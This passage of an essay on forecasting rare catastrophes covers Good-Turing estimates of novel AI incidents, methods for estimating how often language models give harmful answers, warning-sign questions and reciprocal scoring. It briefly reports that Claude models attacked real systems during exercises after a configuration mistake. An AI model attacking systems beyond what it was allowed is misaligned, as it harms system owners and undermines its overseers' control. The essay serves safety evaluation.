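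The time needed depends on how much curators have to write. At five minutes each, explaining FutureSearch's 12,574 rejections would take about 1,050 hours. Choosing a reason and a probability range from a menu might take 20 seconds per rejection, or about 70 hours in total. Some entries would also have to stay confidential. In their paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues name the danger of giving malicious people useful ideas as a challenge for tournaments, and a public list of rejected biological attacks could do that.

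### Incidents of a new kind

Even a complete record of rejections leaves out threats that nobody proposed. Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good found a way to estimate how often such unseen types will turn up:

Chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / total incidents

Suppose a database contains 200 AI incidents, and 14 of them are each the only one of their type. The next incident then has about a 7% chance of being of a new type, because those 14 incidents, 7% of the total, are the only ones whose type would have been new to someone who had seen the other 199.

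The estimate is rough. If another ten types had each occurred exactly twice, its standard error would be about three percentage points. It also assumes that incidents are independent and come from a fixed mix of types, and AI incidents meet neither condition well. One configuration mistake can cause several incidents, as it did when Claude models attacked real systems during exercises, and new models can fail in ways that older ones could not.

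The result also depends on how finely analysts divide incidents into types. With enough detail, all 200 incidents are unique and the next one is certain to be new, while if everything counts as "software failure", nothing is ever new. Analysts therefore need to fix the categories before they count. They also need to avoid sources that favour unusual incidents, as news reports tend to.

A 7% chance of a new type of incident doesn't measure how severe that incident will be. Researchers also can't use a database of minor incidents to estimate how often new kinds of catastrophe occur unless the two arise in similar ways. The database can still be useful alongside a record of rejected scenarios. When an incident of a new type happens, its investigators can check whether a curator had rejected the scenario or nobody had proposed it. A rejection is evidence against the filter, while a scenario nobody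 proposed is a reason to ask more people for ideas.

### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

AI developers can run far more tests than forecasters can answer questions, but users send far more requests than developers can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use smaller-scale tests to estimate what will go wrong across that larger number of requests.

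They start with the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful response. A model may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth, so a prompt that seems harmless after one attempt may still have a measurable risk. They then take the ten riskiest prompts in the test and fit a straight line to a transformed version of their probabilities:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Here p is the probability of a harmful response to a prompt so risky that only one in n is at least as risky, and a and b come from the test data. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 0.1% chance of a harmful response, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third each time, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about 4.6%,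 and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time. This improvement matters because a developer who underestimates the risk may release an unsafe model, but a factor of ten is still a wide margin.

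The method can also require a lot of computation. For many of their tests, Jones and colleagues used a shortcut, calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence. Measuring harmful answers in general meant sampling at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt using fewer responses. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The weights work like counting a sampled question ten times, except that they make harmful answers count for less, because the unsafe version produces too many of them.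 With 500 responses, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 responses from the original model would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) work up to a rare behaviour in steps, without access to the model's internals. For example, they might take the longest tenth of a model's answers, generate prompts similar to those that produced them, take the longest tenth of the new answers, and repeat. After three such steps, the remaining answers represent the most extreme 0.1%. They needed as few as 200 tests to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. But a formula generates their prompts, and changing the formula changes the estimates. They warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

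None of these methods can detect a failure that occurs only on prompts the testers had no chance of sampling. If a realism filter has removed a dangerous situation from the tests, testers could correctly find no risk in every other kind of conversation, and sampling more prompts of those kinds would not reveal the problem.

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. Developers can come closer to meeting this assumption by testing with past conversations, but attackers adapt to a model's defences and users find new uses for it. Searching deliberately for failures can find stranger prompts, but Jones and colleagues point out that it may also find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and that it doesn't show how common the failures are.

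### Warning signs and "anything else"

Forecasters can sometimes learn about an unlikely catastrophe by asking about events that would come before it. Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance, and a warning sign appears 50% of the time when the catastrophe is coming but only 5% of the time otherwise. If the sign appears, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 1%. The sign itself has about a 5% chance of appearing, so a question about it could pass a filter that would remove the question about the catastrophe.

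Karger and colleagues recommend groups of signs that are each closely related to the catastrophe but not to one another. If a second sign were as informative as the first and independent of it, seeing both would raise the chance to about 9%. If the two always appeared together, seeing the second would leave the chance at 1%.

The weak point is the assumed link between the sign and the catastrophe. Organisers can score forecasts of the sign, but they can't check that the sign comes before half of all catastrophes if no catastrophe has ever happened. Forecasters may also fail to react to a sign, since their median estimate of epidemic risk was no higher after an AI model passed the virology test.

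A catch-all question can bring back many rejected threats at once. For example, organisers could publish a list of threats and ask whether anything not on it will kill more than a million people in the next decade. In the earlier example, a company rejects 500 threats that each have a 0.02% chance of happening. FutureSearch's 5% limit would exclude each threat individually, but the chance that at least one happens is about 9.5%, so the combined question would pass.

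People tend to give too little probability to "other" when a list is incomplete, and catch-all questions would show whether forecasters make this mistake. Organisers would need many such questions, on different subjects and periods, because a single "no" would be weak evidence either way. They would also have to state in advance how to treat a disaster with both listed and unlisted causes.

### Forecasting other people's forecasts

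Some questions will not resolve within anyone's lifetime. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests dividing skilled forecasters into two teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. Organisers can then score forecasts about the next century as soon as both teams have answered.

In an experiment, forecasters who used this method were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive for accuracy. The researchers also asked superforecasters to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Nobody could observe these effects directly, because the government could not both adopt and not adopt a policy.

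The method works only if forecasters expect the other team to try. Suppose three forecasters win a prize when they all give the same answer to a question about pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all answer zero without doing any research. Karger and colleagues show that if one forecaster always researches the question carefully and the other two know it, their best strategy is to do the same, provided they expect the research to lead everyone to the same answer.

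Private information is harder to reward. A forecaster who has read an obscure report does best to ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams whose members share what they know. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. Large teams would help less with a warning known only to a few workers at Los Alamos.

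Shared prejudice is a more serious problem for absurd-sounding threats. If forecasters all expect the other team to dismiss a scenario, they score best by dismissing it too, even if some privately disagree. The usual score is also too insensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. Karger and colleagues base rewards on the squared distance from the other team's median, so a forecaster who says 0.1% when the median is 0.001% loses almost nothing. Comparing logarithms would penalize that hundredfold difference more heavily.

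Reciprocal scoring measures agreement among good forecasters, which is useful but not the same as accuracy. Curators could use it to check their decisions. They would show some rejected scenarios to a second team, which would predict the curators' probabilities and give its own. A scenario that the second team considers ten times as likely as the curators did would deserve another look.

### Tired reviewers and invented threats

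All these methods add work for people who are already busy. Adding 90 rejected questions to a tournament of 100 would nearly double its length, and tired forecasters might enter 0.1% for anything that sounds odd. Organisers could instead give each forecaster nine of the 90, chosen at random. With 100 forecasters, each rejected question would still get ten forecasts on average.

An AI system can write thousands of invented threats in an afternoon, and that many would be harder to manage. Suppose the reject pile grows from 900 questions to 90,000 but still contains only 18 events that will happen. If organisers sample 90 questions at random, each now represents 1,000. The estimated number of events is still right on average, but its standard error rises from about 13 to about 134, which is too large to be useful when the true count is 18.

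Organisers could limit how many scenarios each person may submit, or ask people to give a probability for each one and score those probabilities. Someone who submits 1,000 threats at 5% each is predicting about 50 events, and will get a poor score if none of them happens. Scoring would discourage people from exaggerating probabilities, but not from submitting large numbers of threats at one in a million each.

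The organisers could also divide the rejected questions by source before sampling, for example by taking 80 of the 900 human-written questions and ten of the 89,100 machine-written ones. This would bring the standard error for the human-written questions back to about 13. But they would learn almost nothing about the machine-written questions from a sample of ten, so they would in effect be assuming that those threats are harmless. As Tetlock and colleagues argued, somebody has to decide which claims are frivolous. If the organisers record that decision and keep the questions, they can later check whether any of the threats came true.
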